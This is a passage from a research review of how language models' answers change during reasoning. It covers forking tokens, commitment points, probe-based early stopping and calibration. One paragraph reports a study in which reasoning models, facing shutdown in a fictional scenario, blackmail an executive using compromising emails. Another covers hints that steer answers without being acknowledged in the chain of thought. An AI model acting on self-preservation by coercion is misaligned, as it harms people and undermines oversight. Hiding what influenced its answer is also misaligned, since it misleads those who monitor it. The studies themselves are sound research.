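| StoryCloze | Write a story that reaches one of two endings | 7% |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems | 27% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |

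The figure for LastLetter includes many responses in which the answer stayed open until the model wrote the final letters, so the change point was the answer itself and not an earlier decision. AQuA and MMLU also had many change points near the end. A response can fork more than once, so a change point is not necessarily a commitment point, after which the preferred answer no longer changes.

The clearest example of an early fork is a HotpotQA question that required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The most probable answer at first was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34, the response named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year, and nearly all the probability moved to her. Confidence in the leading answer rose from about 40% at the first token to nearly 100% at the last, when the leading answer was wrong. Greedy decoding had led the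 model to an answer other than the one that was most probable at the start.

Other forks were at punctuation. In one GSM8K problem, both change points were at open parentheses that introduced unnecessary details such as "(kWh)". At the second, the leading answer was $3,528 if the model opened the parenthesis and $504 if it wrote a different token. The correct answer, 21, was most probable at the start but disappeared partway through.

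Bigelow and colleagues concluded in 2024 that uncertainty in GPT-3.5 was much more chaotic than its confident final answers suggested, and that language models are often one token away from a very different response.

### How much of the movement is noise

Thirty continuations still give a noisy estimate. For an answer with a true probability of 0.5, the difference between two neighboring positions has a standard error of 0.13 if only one token at each passes the 5% cut-off. A plot of these estimates would jump by ten percentage points or more even if the true probability stayed constant.

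Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used far more samples in *Forking Fast*. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 MMLU questions, with 200 continuations per branch and 1.77 billion tokens in total. They resampled at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which writes longer responses. They also analyzed two questions with 1,000 continuations per branch.

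As the number of samples rose, most of the fluctuation disappeared, and the curves became flat or drifted slowly, apart from a few sharp forks. On the two questions with the most data, separate batches of samples differed by 0.98 to 1.01 times the amount expected from sampling error alone. That match is almost guaranteed, because the samples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The smoothness of the curves is more informative, because the sampling procedure did not require neighboring positions to have similar distributions.

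The remaining forks were very local. With 30 continuations per branch, checking every 16 tokens instead of every 4 more than doubled the error near forks, effectively missing them.

The sharp forks are therefore real, but the small, constant movement around them is mostly an artifact of measurement. This weakens the claim that almost any token might redirect a response. The 2026 experiments do not show how many of the change points in GPT-3.5 were genuine, because they used different models and did not repeat the earlier experiments.

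The formula in the 2024 paper is another reason to doubt the most chaotic version of the earlier picture. It weights each sampled continuation by its own probability, but likely continuations already appear more often in a random sample, so their probability is counted twice. The probabilities of long texts also differ enormously, so if the paper used the formula as written, one or two continuations could dominate each estimate.

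The other reason comes from a second analysis in the same paper, which estimated how likely a response is to avoid every token that would greatly change the answer distribution. This probability averaged only 0.20 on CoinFlip, yet for most CoinFlip questions the model was certain of one answer from beginning to end. Both results can't be true of exact probabilities, because if an answer is almost certain at some position, every likely next token must usually lead to it. The low average is probably due to noise or an error in the estimates for individual branches.

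*Forking Fast* covers only multiple-choice questions, and it cut continuations off at 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. In one DeepSeek example, the apparent fork was a point after which continuations stopped reaching an answer. The paper also introduces a way to smooth estimates from small samples. With 30 samples per branch and every fourth token checked, smoothing worked about as well as tripling the number of samples. But its advantage disappeared at large forks, and its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the two questions used to develop it. An autonomous AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft of the paper under human direction.

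### Are high-entropy tokens the forking tokens?

Some high-entropy tokens are forks, but most probably are not. Many researchers label the top 20% of tokens by entropy as forks, which would be 60 tokens in a 300-token response, but resampling finds only a few sharp forks. The bound derived earlier implies that a high-entropy token can change the answer but does not necessarily do so.

Near-certain tokens, on the other hand, can almost be ruled out. Let $p$ be the probability of the token the model writes, $q$ the probability of an answer before it, $q_{\text{after}}$ the probability after it, and $q_{\text{other}}$ the average probability after the alternatives. Because $q$ is the weighted average of the last two,

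$$q_{\text{after}} - q = (1-p)\,(q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{other}}).$$

Writing a token with probability $p$ can't change an answer's probability by more than $1-p$. A token with a probability of 0.95 can therefore change it by at most 5 percentage points. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found that about half of the tokens Qwen3-8B generated on competition mathematics had an entropy below 0.01. The top token at such a position has a probability of at least 0.998, so writing it changes any answer's probability by at most 0.2 percentage points. A search for tokens that change the answer could skip those positions and miss very little, except in the rare cases where the model wrote an improbable alternative.

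Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues found almost no correlation in GPT-3.5 between a token's probability and its probability of being a change point, and many of the strongest change points were at high-probability tokens. If some of those tokens were nearly certain, this limit implies that the large jumps there must have come from noise, or from a change at a neighboring token that the statistical model misplaced.

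#### Evidence from training

Much of the evidence that high-entropy tokens matter comes from reinforcement learning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* trained models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-32B then averaged 70.7% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6% when trained on all tokens. For Qwen3-8B the gain was only half a point. Training on the other 80% of tokens greatly reduced accuracy. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", which connect steps or introduce assumptions.

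These results show that high-entropy tokens are useful for training, but such tokens don't necessarily decide the answer to a particular question. Part of the effect arises because the update to a token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, so a token the model was already certain to write contributes almost nothing to training, whatever its role in the reasoning. The paper attributes the gains to exploration, meaning that the model tries a greater variety of solutions.

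In another of its experiments, which comes closer to a causal test, the researchers changed the sampling temperature separately for high-entropy and low-entropy tokens. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy more for high-entropy tokens than for low-entropy ones, while raising it for low-entropy tokens could produce nonsense. This shows that the model benefits from variety at high-entropy positions, but not which of those positions would have led to a different answer.

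Other training methods use entropy as a rough guide and correct for its flaws. *TreeAdv* (2026) creates branches at high-entropy tokens but excludes whitespace, brackets and other formatting, on the grounds that they rarely lead to meaningful alternatives. That rule would have excluded the two parentheses in the GSM8K example, though a few striking cases don't show that such forks are common. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), the highest-entropy tokens were often close together, so several branches tested nearly the same decision. Spacing the branch points apart raised the pass rate from 12.0 to as much as 15.3, and choosing them by the entropy of whole sentences worked even better.

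#### Evidence from the text itself

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares high-entropy tokens with "planning tokens", which are tokens in statements of strategy. More than half of the planning tokens were in the top 30% by entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Most of the other high-entropy tokens reflected variation in phrasing or in the details of a calculation. The "planning" label describes what a token appears to do, and the comparison doesn't measure whether replacing a planning token would change the answer.

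In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) measure whether replacing a token changes the model's final answer. The model has to decide whether two numbers in financial documents refer to the same fact. They take the highest-entropy positions in a response, replace the token at each with likely alternatives, and let the model continue several times. If enough of the continuations end in a different answer, they count the position as a fork. They introduced this check because high-entropy positions also include choices between words with nearly the same meaning, such as "company" and "company's". In their best-trained model, the tokens at forks were often words tied to the decision, such as "different" and "not".

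Their check has two weaknesses as evidence about entropy. It covers only high-entropy positions, so it can reject false forks there but can't find real forks at lower entropy. It also compares the continuations' answers with the answer in the original response, rather than with the answers the model usually gives when the original token is kept. If the model is evenly split between two answers at some point, about half of the continuations will differ from the original answer even if replacing the token has no effect.

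*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests which parts of a chain of thought a model needs in order to answer, by deleting part of the chain and forcing an answer from the rest. Across six models, keeping the sentences with the highest or lowest entropy was generally no better than keeping random ones. Keeping low-entropy tokens helped in mathematics, but mainly because digits tend to have low entropy. These results are evidence about where a finished chain holds the information needed for the answer, which may be far from where the model chose between answers.

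A direct test would measure both token entropy and the change in the distribution of eventual answers at every token of many responses. The Llama data from *Forking Fast* would suit this test, since resampling at every token already requires the next-token probabilities.

### When sentences change the answer

A decision may take a whole sentence to express, so some researchers resample sentences instead of tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues kept only the continuations in which the new sentence had a different meaning from the original, and compared the final answers with those from continuations that included the original sentence. They found that plans and expressions of doubt had the largest effects on the answer.

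In one example, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts from the rule that each base-16 digit takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The chance of a correct final answer falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't reveal the change, because it hasn't yet done the calculation.

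Words such as "wait" and "suppose" often open sentences of doubt or planning, and they are also among the tokens with the highest average entropy in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, so it is plausible that some high-entropy tokens start important changes of direction. But this evidence is about the words in general, and any particular "wait" may lead back to the same answer. Bogdan and colleagues also chose problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, so their results show which sentences matter when the answer is uncertain, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

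Replacing a sentence once can understate the importance of its content, because the model may repeat the idea a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the response. They tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI system about to be shut down has found compromising emails about the executive responsible. With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence had roughly similar effects on whether the model resorted to blackmail. Once the researchers removed the content completely, plans stood out as more important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect.

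An answer can also change gradually, rather than at a single token. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model MMLU questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each question they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and added the first sentence of the chain, then the first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 continuations at each step.

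The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the whole chain of thought. The martingale property does not rule this out, because the text came from a model that had seen the hint and the continuations came from one that had not. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. A search for a single decisive token would have found none in most of these responses, even though the hint had changed the answer.

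## When the model settles on an answer

A model often writes a good deal of reasoning after its preferred answer has stopped changing. Some studies find that the answer is often settled before the reasoning starts, while others find that it isn't settled until the last few lines. These findings differ partly because the studies use different models and tasks, and partly because researchers use the word "commitment" for several different events.

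### One response, five commitment points

Suppose a model writes ten sentences of reasoning about the capital of Australia and then answers "Canberra". Its only serious alternative is "Sydney". After each sentence, a researcher makes a copy of the model answer at once and records the forced-answer probability of Canberra. At the same points, a probe on the model's activations estimates the probability that the model will eventually answer Canberra. These numbers are invented:

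| Sentences written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Probe | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Five definitions of the commitment point give five different positions:

| Definition | Sentences written | Reasoning still to come |
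|---|---|---|
| First correct forced answer | 0 | 100% |
| Probe's first reading of at least 0.9 | 2 | 80% |
| Preferred forced answer never changes again | 6 | 40% |
| Largest single rise in forced-answer confidence | 7 | 30% |
| Forced-answer probability stays above 0.8 | 8 | 20% |

The forced answer is correct before any reasoning, but only by 0.55 to 0.45, and it changes four times afterward. The probe reaches 0.92 while the forced answer is still Sydney, but both readings can be accurate because the probe predicts the eventual answer.

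Of these five points, only the one the probe identifies can be used to make a decision while the model is still writing. Recognizing the first correct answer requires knowing the correct answer. The other three can only be identified once the text is finished, because a later sentence could bring another change or a larger rise. Any series that moves, even pure noise, has a largest rise and a last change, so finding them does not show that the model decided anything at those points.

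Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues apply a threshold to the eventual-answer distribution instead. Their commitment point is the first check after which one answer keeps a probability of at least 0.8 until the end. They check every 16 tokens and sample 16 continuations each time, so an answer must appear in at least 13 of them to pass. An answer with a true probability of 0.9 would fall short about 7% of the time. Over ten checks, the chance of at least one miss is about 50%, and each miss pushes the measured commitment point later. Any definition that requires an unbroken run is sensitive to noise in this way.

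### Early commitment in short calculations

Zhang and colleagues measured how long before stating an answer a model settles on it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to decide, for example, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and give its verdict on the last of five lines. The researchers estimated the probability of each verdict at every token. They counted the model as committed from the first token at which its eventual verdict had a probability of at least 0.88, provided that verdict then stayed more probable than the other until a program could read it in the text.

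In three versions of this task, the model committed to an answer, on average, 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict was readable, which took 41 to 54 tokens. In another task, the model had to say which of two sums was larger. It committed 31 tokens before the verdict was readable, which took about 37 tokens. The model had therefore typically settled after five or six tokens, before it could have written out both sums.

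These early preferences were not always right. Accuracy was 100% on the even-or-odd questions but 84% on the comparisons. In eight of the ten wrong comparisons, the model had settled on its wrong answer before stating it, by an average of 19 tokens. The measure therefore tracks the answer the model eventually gives, whether or not it is correct.

The responses in this experiment were very short, and the fixed five-line format always leaves some tokens between the end of the calculation and the verdict. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with templates that made the start of the verdict easier to identify, the lead was shorter but still positive.

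### Sudden rises in longer reasoning

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the largest rise in forced-answer confidence. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the probability of the answer's most likely first token. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on questions from MATH-500, AIME 2025 (a difficult mathematics competition), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA).

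In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times as big as the second-largest. A steady climb would give a ratio close to 1, so this is good evidence that confidence usually rises suddenly in these responses. The timing of the largest rise varied widely between models. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in gemma-4, depending on the dataset, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

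In its solutions to MATH-500 problems, gpt-oss-20b was often fairly confident in a different answer before its confidence in the final answer rose. Responses where this happened averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for responses that went straight to the final answer.

Scalena and colleagues excluded many responses from the results. They dropped cases in which the model answered correctly without reasoning, and cases in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. Both exclusions make sense for a study of what reasoning contributes, but many of the excluded responses were probably settled from the start, so including them would move the average commitment point earlier. Requiring a large total rise also makes it easier to find a large single rise.

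### Easy questions and hard ones

The excluded cases are common on easy questions. Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the letter a reasoning model would finally choose: a probe, a forced answer, and another language model that read the reasoning so far and named an answer only if the text indicated one. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on a corrected version of MMLU, where most questions require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond.

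On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only much later. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout the reasoning. One of these questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's probabilities hardly changed.

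On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarize the contrast with MMLU by the difference in how fast the monitor's and the probe's accuracy improve during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty had much less effect in that model.

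On MMLU, the forced answers were also accurate early on, so the model could usually have answered without the reasoning that followed. High probe confidence alone would show only that the final answer was predictable.

Among DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller distilled versions, the final answer to an MMLU question also tended to be predictable earlier in larger models. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Larger models may recall some answers that smaller ones have to work out.

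### Commitment in an agent's decisions

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tracked how gpt-oss-20b chose actions. The model had to cross a map drawn in text, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It reasoned before each move, for a median of 1,480 tokens. For 1,276 moves, the researchers interrupted this reasoning at up to 80 points per move and read the probabilities of the four directions.

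The researchers defined commitment as the point after which the preferred direction never changed again. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. The preferred direction changed six times on average before commitment.

For the same moves, the point at which the model settles also depends on how settling is defined. The model typically first mentioned a direction as a possible move 30% of the way through its reasoning, but the probability of the eventual move stayed above 0.8 only from 65% onward. Depending on which event counts as settling, 70%, 51% or 35% of the reasoning remains.

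Some of the early commitments may have been default guesses that happened to match the final choice. Before any reasoning, "right" already had an average probability of 0.66 on moves where the model eventually went right, while "up" and "down" each averaged 0.14 on moves where the model eventually went in that direction. The median commitment was earliest for moves to the right, at 39%, and latest for moves down, at 61%.

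Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that the preferred direction would change at least once more. This figure covers only cases in which the model switched away from the eventual move and later returned to it. A live monitor cannot identify the eventual move in advance, so it would also count directions that had a probability above 0.9 but that the model did not finally choose. Its rate of later changes would therefore be at least as high.

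Okcu and colleagues describe commitment as gradual, whereas Scalena and colleagues found sudden rises in the same model. The average probability of the eventual move rose smoothly, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. But averaging many sudden rises at different times would also produce a smooth curve, so this doesn't show that individual decisions were gradual. The six changes per move are better evidence that these decisions often shifted several times. Choosing a route also differs from solving an equation, where a single step may suddenly reveal the answer.

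### Late commitment in written addition

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that models committed to an answer much later. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and two earlier checkpoints from its training added two numbers with four or six digits each, and Dalton forced an answer after every step of the written working. A response counted as committed once its forced answer was correct and stayed correct at every later step.

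Halfway through the working, 0% to 18.8% of responses met this standard, depending on the length of the numbers, which checkpoint had written the text and which one gave the forced answer. The range rose to 0% to 44.4% at 80% of the way through, and 40.0% to 84.4% at the end. The final range was not higher partly because this definition never counts a stable wrong answer as commitment.

Among responses that ended in the right sum, the models could often give that sum when forced to answer before any working. Accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered near the end. If commitment were defined as the first correct answer, many of these commitments would fall at the very start, but under Dalton's definition, most fall in the last fifth or do not occur at all.

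The dip probably reflects the effect of forcing an answer more than a change in the model's eventual answer. If the text has just reached "7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1", a model asked for the final answer may give one of these partial results. When the fully trained model completed its own working, it reached the right sum on 68 of the 77 problems in this test, or 88%. If we treat those responses as typical, the martingale property implies that the eventual-answer probability of the right sum averaged roughly 0.88 throughout the working, so the model was likely to reach the right sum even at points where it couldn't state it.

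Dalton also trained linear probes to detect carries in the activations, and warns that information a probe can decode is not necessarily a settled answer. The warning is sound, but these probes are weak evidence for it. At the end of the prompt, they identified whether a column would receive a carry with 71% to 74% accuracy, against 57% for always guessing the more common case. Two-thirds of the way through the working, they were at most a few points above that baseline. Probes for the digits of the sum did no better than guessing, so the experiment doesn't show a final answer that was decodable but unsettled. The Python question at the end of this section is a clearer example.

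### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of commitment. In the agent study, changing the definition moved the typical commitment point from 30% to 65% of the way through the reasoning, with the model, task and responses held fixed. That shift is about as large as the difference between gemma-4 and gpt-oss-20b under a single definition.

The exclusions help explain why Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the task, while Boppana and colleagues emphasized difficulty. Easy questions look different mainly because a model can often answer them without reasoning. Scalena and colleagues removed the cases in which the model answered correctly without reasoning, which left a smaller difficulty effect in their data.

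Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, with sixteen models on four sets of questions. Their published figures imply the following shares of the variance in commitment time:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 16% |
| Task | 3% |
| Particular combinations of model and task | 17% |
| Individual responses by one model on one task | 64% |

So the model and the task together leave most of the variation unexplained. The last row includes both differences between questions in the same set and sampling noise, because the researchers generated one response per question. The task's share may be small partly because three of the four sets contain school-level arithmetic or science, so they don't span the range from easy recall to graduate-level science.

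The model also tends to settle on an answer proportionally later in longer responses. In the agent study, the median commitment point was 32% of the way through responses in the shortest quarter and 60% of the way through those in the longest quarter. A fixed rule such as "stop halfway" would therefore cut off many long responses before the model had settled on an answer.

### Why a settled model keeps writing

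A model may keep checking an answer it never changes. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted the sentences in which a model proposed an answer and could plausibly have stopped. They tested three 32-billion-parameter models on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. In 84% to 89% of responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average.

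At least half of the proposals before the final one were immediately followed by a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm", compared with only about 2% of final proposals. Cheng and colleagues investigated whether the model's internal confidence affects whether it stops or reopens the question. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then took the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings. This difference is a direction in activation space, which they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model was writing.

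Adding the direction, starting at a proposal midway through the reasoning, reduced later proposals by 4.2 on average and shortened the response by about 1,300 tokens. Subtracting it led to 4.8 more proposals and about 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case, so most of the extra checking on these questions was not correcting errors.

Confidence is only partly connected to stopping. The model's stated confidence ratings had a correlation of just 0.15 with whether it stopped after a proposal. (The highest possible correlation in these data was 0.59, because final proposals are much rarer than earlier ones.) A direction built from the difference between final and earlier proposals also changed how often the model backtracked, but had much less effect on the stated ratings. Something besides the model's stated confidence must influence when it stops.

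### What token-level signals do around commitment

Token entropy can stay high after a model has settled on an answer, because the model may be uncertain about tokens that don't affect the answer. For example, the choice between "Wait" and wrapping up often doesn't change it. Cheng and colleagues found no significant relationship between a sentence's entropy and whether it proposed the final answer or an earlier one.

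Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, found a signal at a related point, the first place in the reasoning where the model derives its final answer. They measured what they call token confidence, the average negative log-probability of the 20 most likely next tokens:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \ln p_t(k).$$

Token confidence is high when one token has almost all the probability, because the other 19 tokens in the calculation are then extremely unlikely. When averaged over 3,200 responses aligned on the answer's first appearance, token confidence spiked at the answer. The log-probability of the chosen token led to the same conclusion.

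The spike in token confidence may not come with a visible drop in entropy. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the other 19 tokens share the rest equally. Token confidence is then 7.2 and entropy is 0.12 bits. If the top token's probability rises to 0.9999, token confidence jumps to 11.5, but entropy falls by only about 0.12 bits, to nearly zero. Token confidence is much more sensitive than entropy to differences between nearly certain tokens.

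Nagle and colleagues note that the spike is hard to see in a single response. They compare the method to brain-recording research, where scientists average many noisy trials to bring out the brain's response to an event. Averaging works only if the time of the event is known, but a live monitor has to find the answer's position itself.

The spike may also come from writing an answer rather than from settling on one. After "340 + 68 =", the digits of 408 are nearly certain, but so are the digits of an intermediate result, such as 340 after "17 × 20 =". Comparing final answers with intermediate results would show how much of the spike is specific to the final answer. The model also doesn't always settle on an answer at the same time as it writes one. In the short calculations, it settled before stating its verdict. In 63% of decisions in the agent study, it mentioned some direction before it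 committed.

The model's word choice also shifts. In data from Nagle and colleagues, "hmm" and "okay" were more frequent before the answer first appeared, and "another" was more frequent after it. But computing those rates for a response again requires knowing where the answer is.

### Stopping once the answer is settled

Simple token-level signals are hard to use in a single response, so Nagle and colleagues trained a small network, TERMINATOR, to detect when the answer has already appeared. Another language model labeled where the final answer first appeared in each training response. TERMINATOR is a single transformer layer that reads the generating model's last-layer activations at every token. The software ends the reasoning when most of TERMINATOR's ten latest predictions are positive.

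Across four sets of mathematics, coding and science questions, TERMINATOR shortened the reasoning by 14% to 55% on average. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the average time per response fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds. Nagle and colleagues compared it with methods that rely on the model's answer confidence or consistency. DEER stops when average token probability passes a threshold, and Dynasor stops when eight forced answers in a row match. TERMINATOR had one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and length in 14 of 16 combinations of model and test. Its savings can nearly disappear on unfamiliar material. With a version trained only on coding problems, the model's reasoning on GPQA was still 96% of its usual length.

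Boppana and colleagues used their probe's confidence directly to decide when to stop generation. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% halved token use and also kept 97% of the original accuracy. The probe also supplied the answer, which is practical only when the options are known in advance. This stopping rule also depends on how well the probe's confidence is calibrated on the questions being asked.

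Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on MATH-500 to detect when the model had reached its final answer, and varied how many positive readings in a row were needed to stop generation. With one reading, the method saved 39% of the tokens on held-out MATH-500 problems but kept only 89% of the full accuracy. Requiring five readings, which protects against brief fluctuations, saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

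### Whether later text can still correct errors

Text after a commitment point may seem useless because of how researchers define that point. Suppose a model solves 100 problems and checks its first answer to each one. Its first answers are right on 95 problems, and the checks fix the other five. If commitment is the point after which the answer never changes, it comes at the first answer in 95 responses and at the corrected answer in the other five. The text after commitment therefore never affects the answer, but stopping at the first answer would have reduced accuracy from 100% to 95%.

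Scalena and colleagues tried to test the influence of later text directly. In gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, they changed a share of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction and then forced a new answer. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same:

| Numbers changed | Changes before the commitment point | Changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

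The researchers conclude that the reasoning after commitment has little or no effect on the answer, but their comparison is biased toward that conclusion. When they changed the text after commitment, the model could still read the intact working that had led to its answer, whereas when they changed the text before commitment, they also removed the later text, so the model had only the damaged working. And when half of the numbers after commitment were changed, the answer was different in 28% of cases, so the model was using that text to some extent.

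The agent study provides further evidence that new text can overturn a strong preference. Okcu and colleagues inserted a claim that the model's second choice of direction was correct, then forced the model to choose immediately. Even where the model's eventual move had a probability of at least 0.95, the forced choice switched to the direction in the claim in 62.5% of cases. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases across all confidence levels. Forcing a choice right after such a blunt claim may overstate the lasting effect, since the model had no chance to reject the claim first.

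Natural reasoning can also correct a confident error. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about what a print statement outputs in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the reasoning addressed the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer. A rule that stopped the reasoning when the probe first reached 90% would have returned the wrong answer.

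Such reversals appear to be uncommon. In DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU questions, signs of reconsideration, such as backtracking or a sudden realization, were less than half as frequent per step when the probe's confidence was high throughout (0.020 compared with 0.045). Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that these expressions usually reflect real uncertainty. However, they could not establish a consistent order between these expressions and changes in the probe's reading. The pattern varied with the model, the dataset, and the size of the window they searched.

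Further reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call it a "rescue" when the correct answer isn't the most probable at the start but is at the end, and an "escape" when the reverse happens. Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of such patterns, so the value of further reasoning can differ between them, depending on how many errors it corrects and how many it introduces.

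A practical way to measure the effect of stopping early is to stop at a signal available during generation and compare the accuracy with that of the full reasoning. On ZebraLogic, stopping with the probe from Scalena and colleagues reduced accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of the tokens. Some of that loss comes from the probe firing too early, and some may come from corrections the model never got to make.

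## What makes answer confidence calibrated or overconfident

A model that has only learned to predict text is often well calibrated about its answers, even though its training never scored whole answers. Later training and long chains of thought tend to disturb this calibration. The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure the model's confidence, and the same chain of thought can worsen calibration on one measure while improving it on another.

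### How training on tokens can calibrate answers

During pretraining, a model's loss at each position is the surprisal of the next token in the training text. Earlier work found that this gives base models well-calibrated next-token probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why the calibration might extend to whole answers. The paper measures confidence by consistency, the share of sampled replies that give the most common answer when replies are grouped by meaning.

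Suppose that on questions where this share is 70%, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. Then there is a simple way to reduce the loss. Multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by the same factor, so that their total falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and scale everything else up from 0.3 to 0.4. When the leading answer is right, the surprisal of the correct text rises by $\log_2(0.7/0.6) = 0.22$ bits. In the other 40% of cases it falls by $\log_2(0.4/0.3) = 0.42$ bits. The average saving is

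$$0.4 \times 0.415 - 0.6 \times 0.222 \approx 0.033 \text{ bits per question}.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind, based on its confidence in the leading answer, would lower its expected loss. They also prove an approximate version for models that are nearly calibrated.

The theorem doesn't show that real training reaches this point. The saving in the example is tiny, and a language model never outputs its confidence in an answer as a separate number that training could correct. It can only change next-token probabilities. Let $w$ be the factor applied to the leading answer's wordings, and $g(v)$ the probability that the model ends at that answer if the next token is $v$. The adjusted next-token distribution is then

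$$p'(v) \propto p(v)\,\big[1 - g(v) + w\,g(v)\big].$$

The quantity $g(v)$ comes from the eventual-answer distribution. For example, a reply about the capital of France might open with "Paris" (probability 0.4), after which the answer is always Paris, or with "The" (0.6), after which the answer is Paris half the time. The total probability of Paris is 0.7. Reducing it to 0.6 requires a $w$ of 0.64, which changes the opening probabilities to 0.34 and 0.66 and lowers the chance of Paris after "The" from 0.5 to 0.39. A network can learn these changes only if it can estimate, before writing anything, how often "The" leads to Paris, but it doesn't need to estimate whether Paris is correct.

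The whole argument has three links, and only one of them has a full proof:

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no adjustment that would be easy for the model to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a similar but weaker result |
| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers in advance | Conjectured, with a proof that a small added circuit could compute them |

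The argument applies to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, for instance, because its questions invite common misconceptions.

### Which models are calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and response style. The models came from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, and had from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They answered trivia questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and math problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after a chain of thought. The researchers sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1.

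| Model | Direct answer | Answer after a chain of thought, in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

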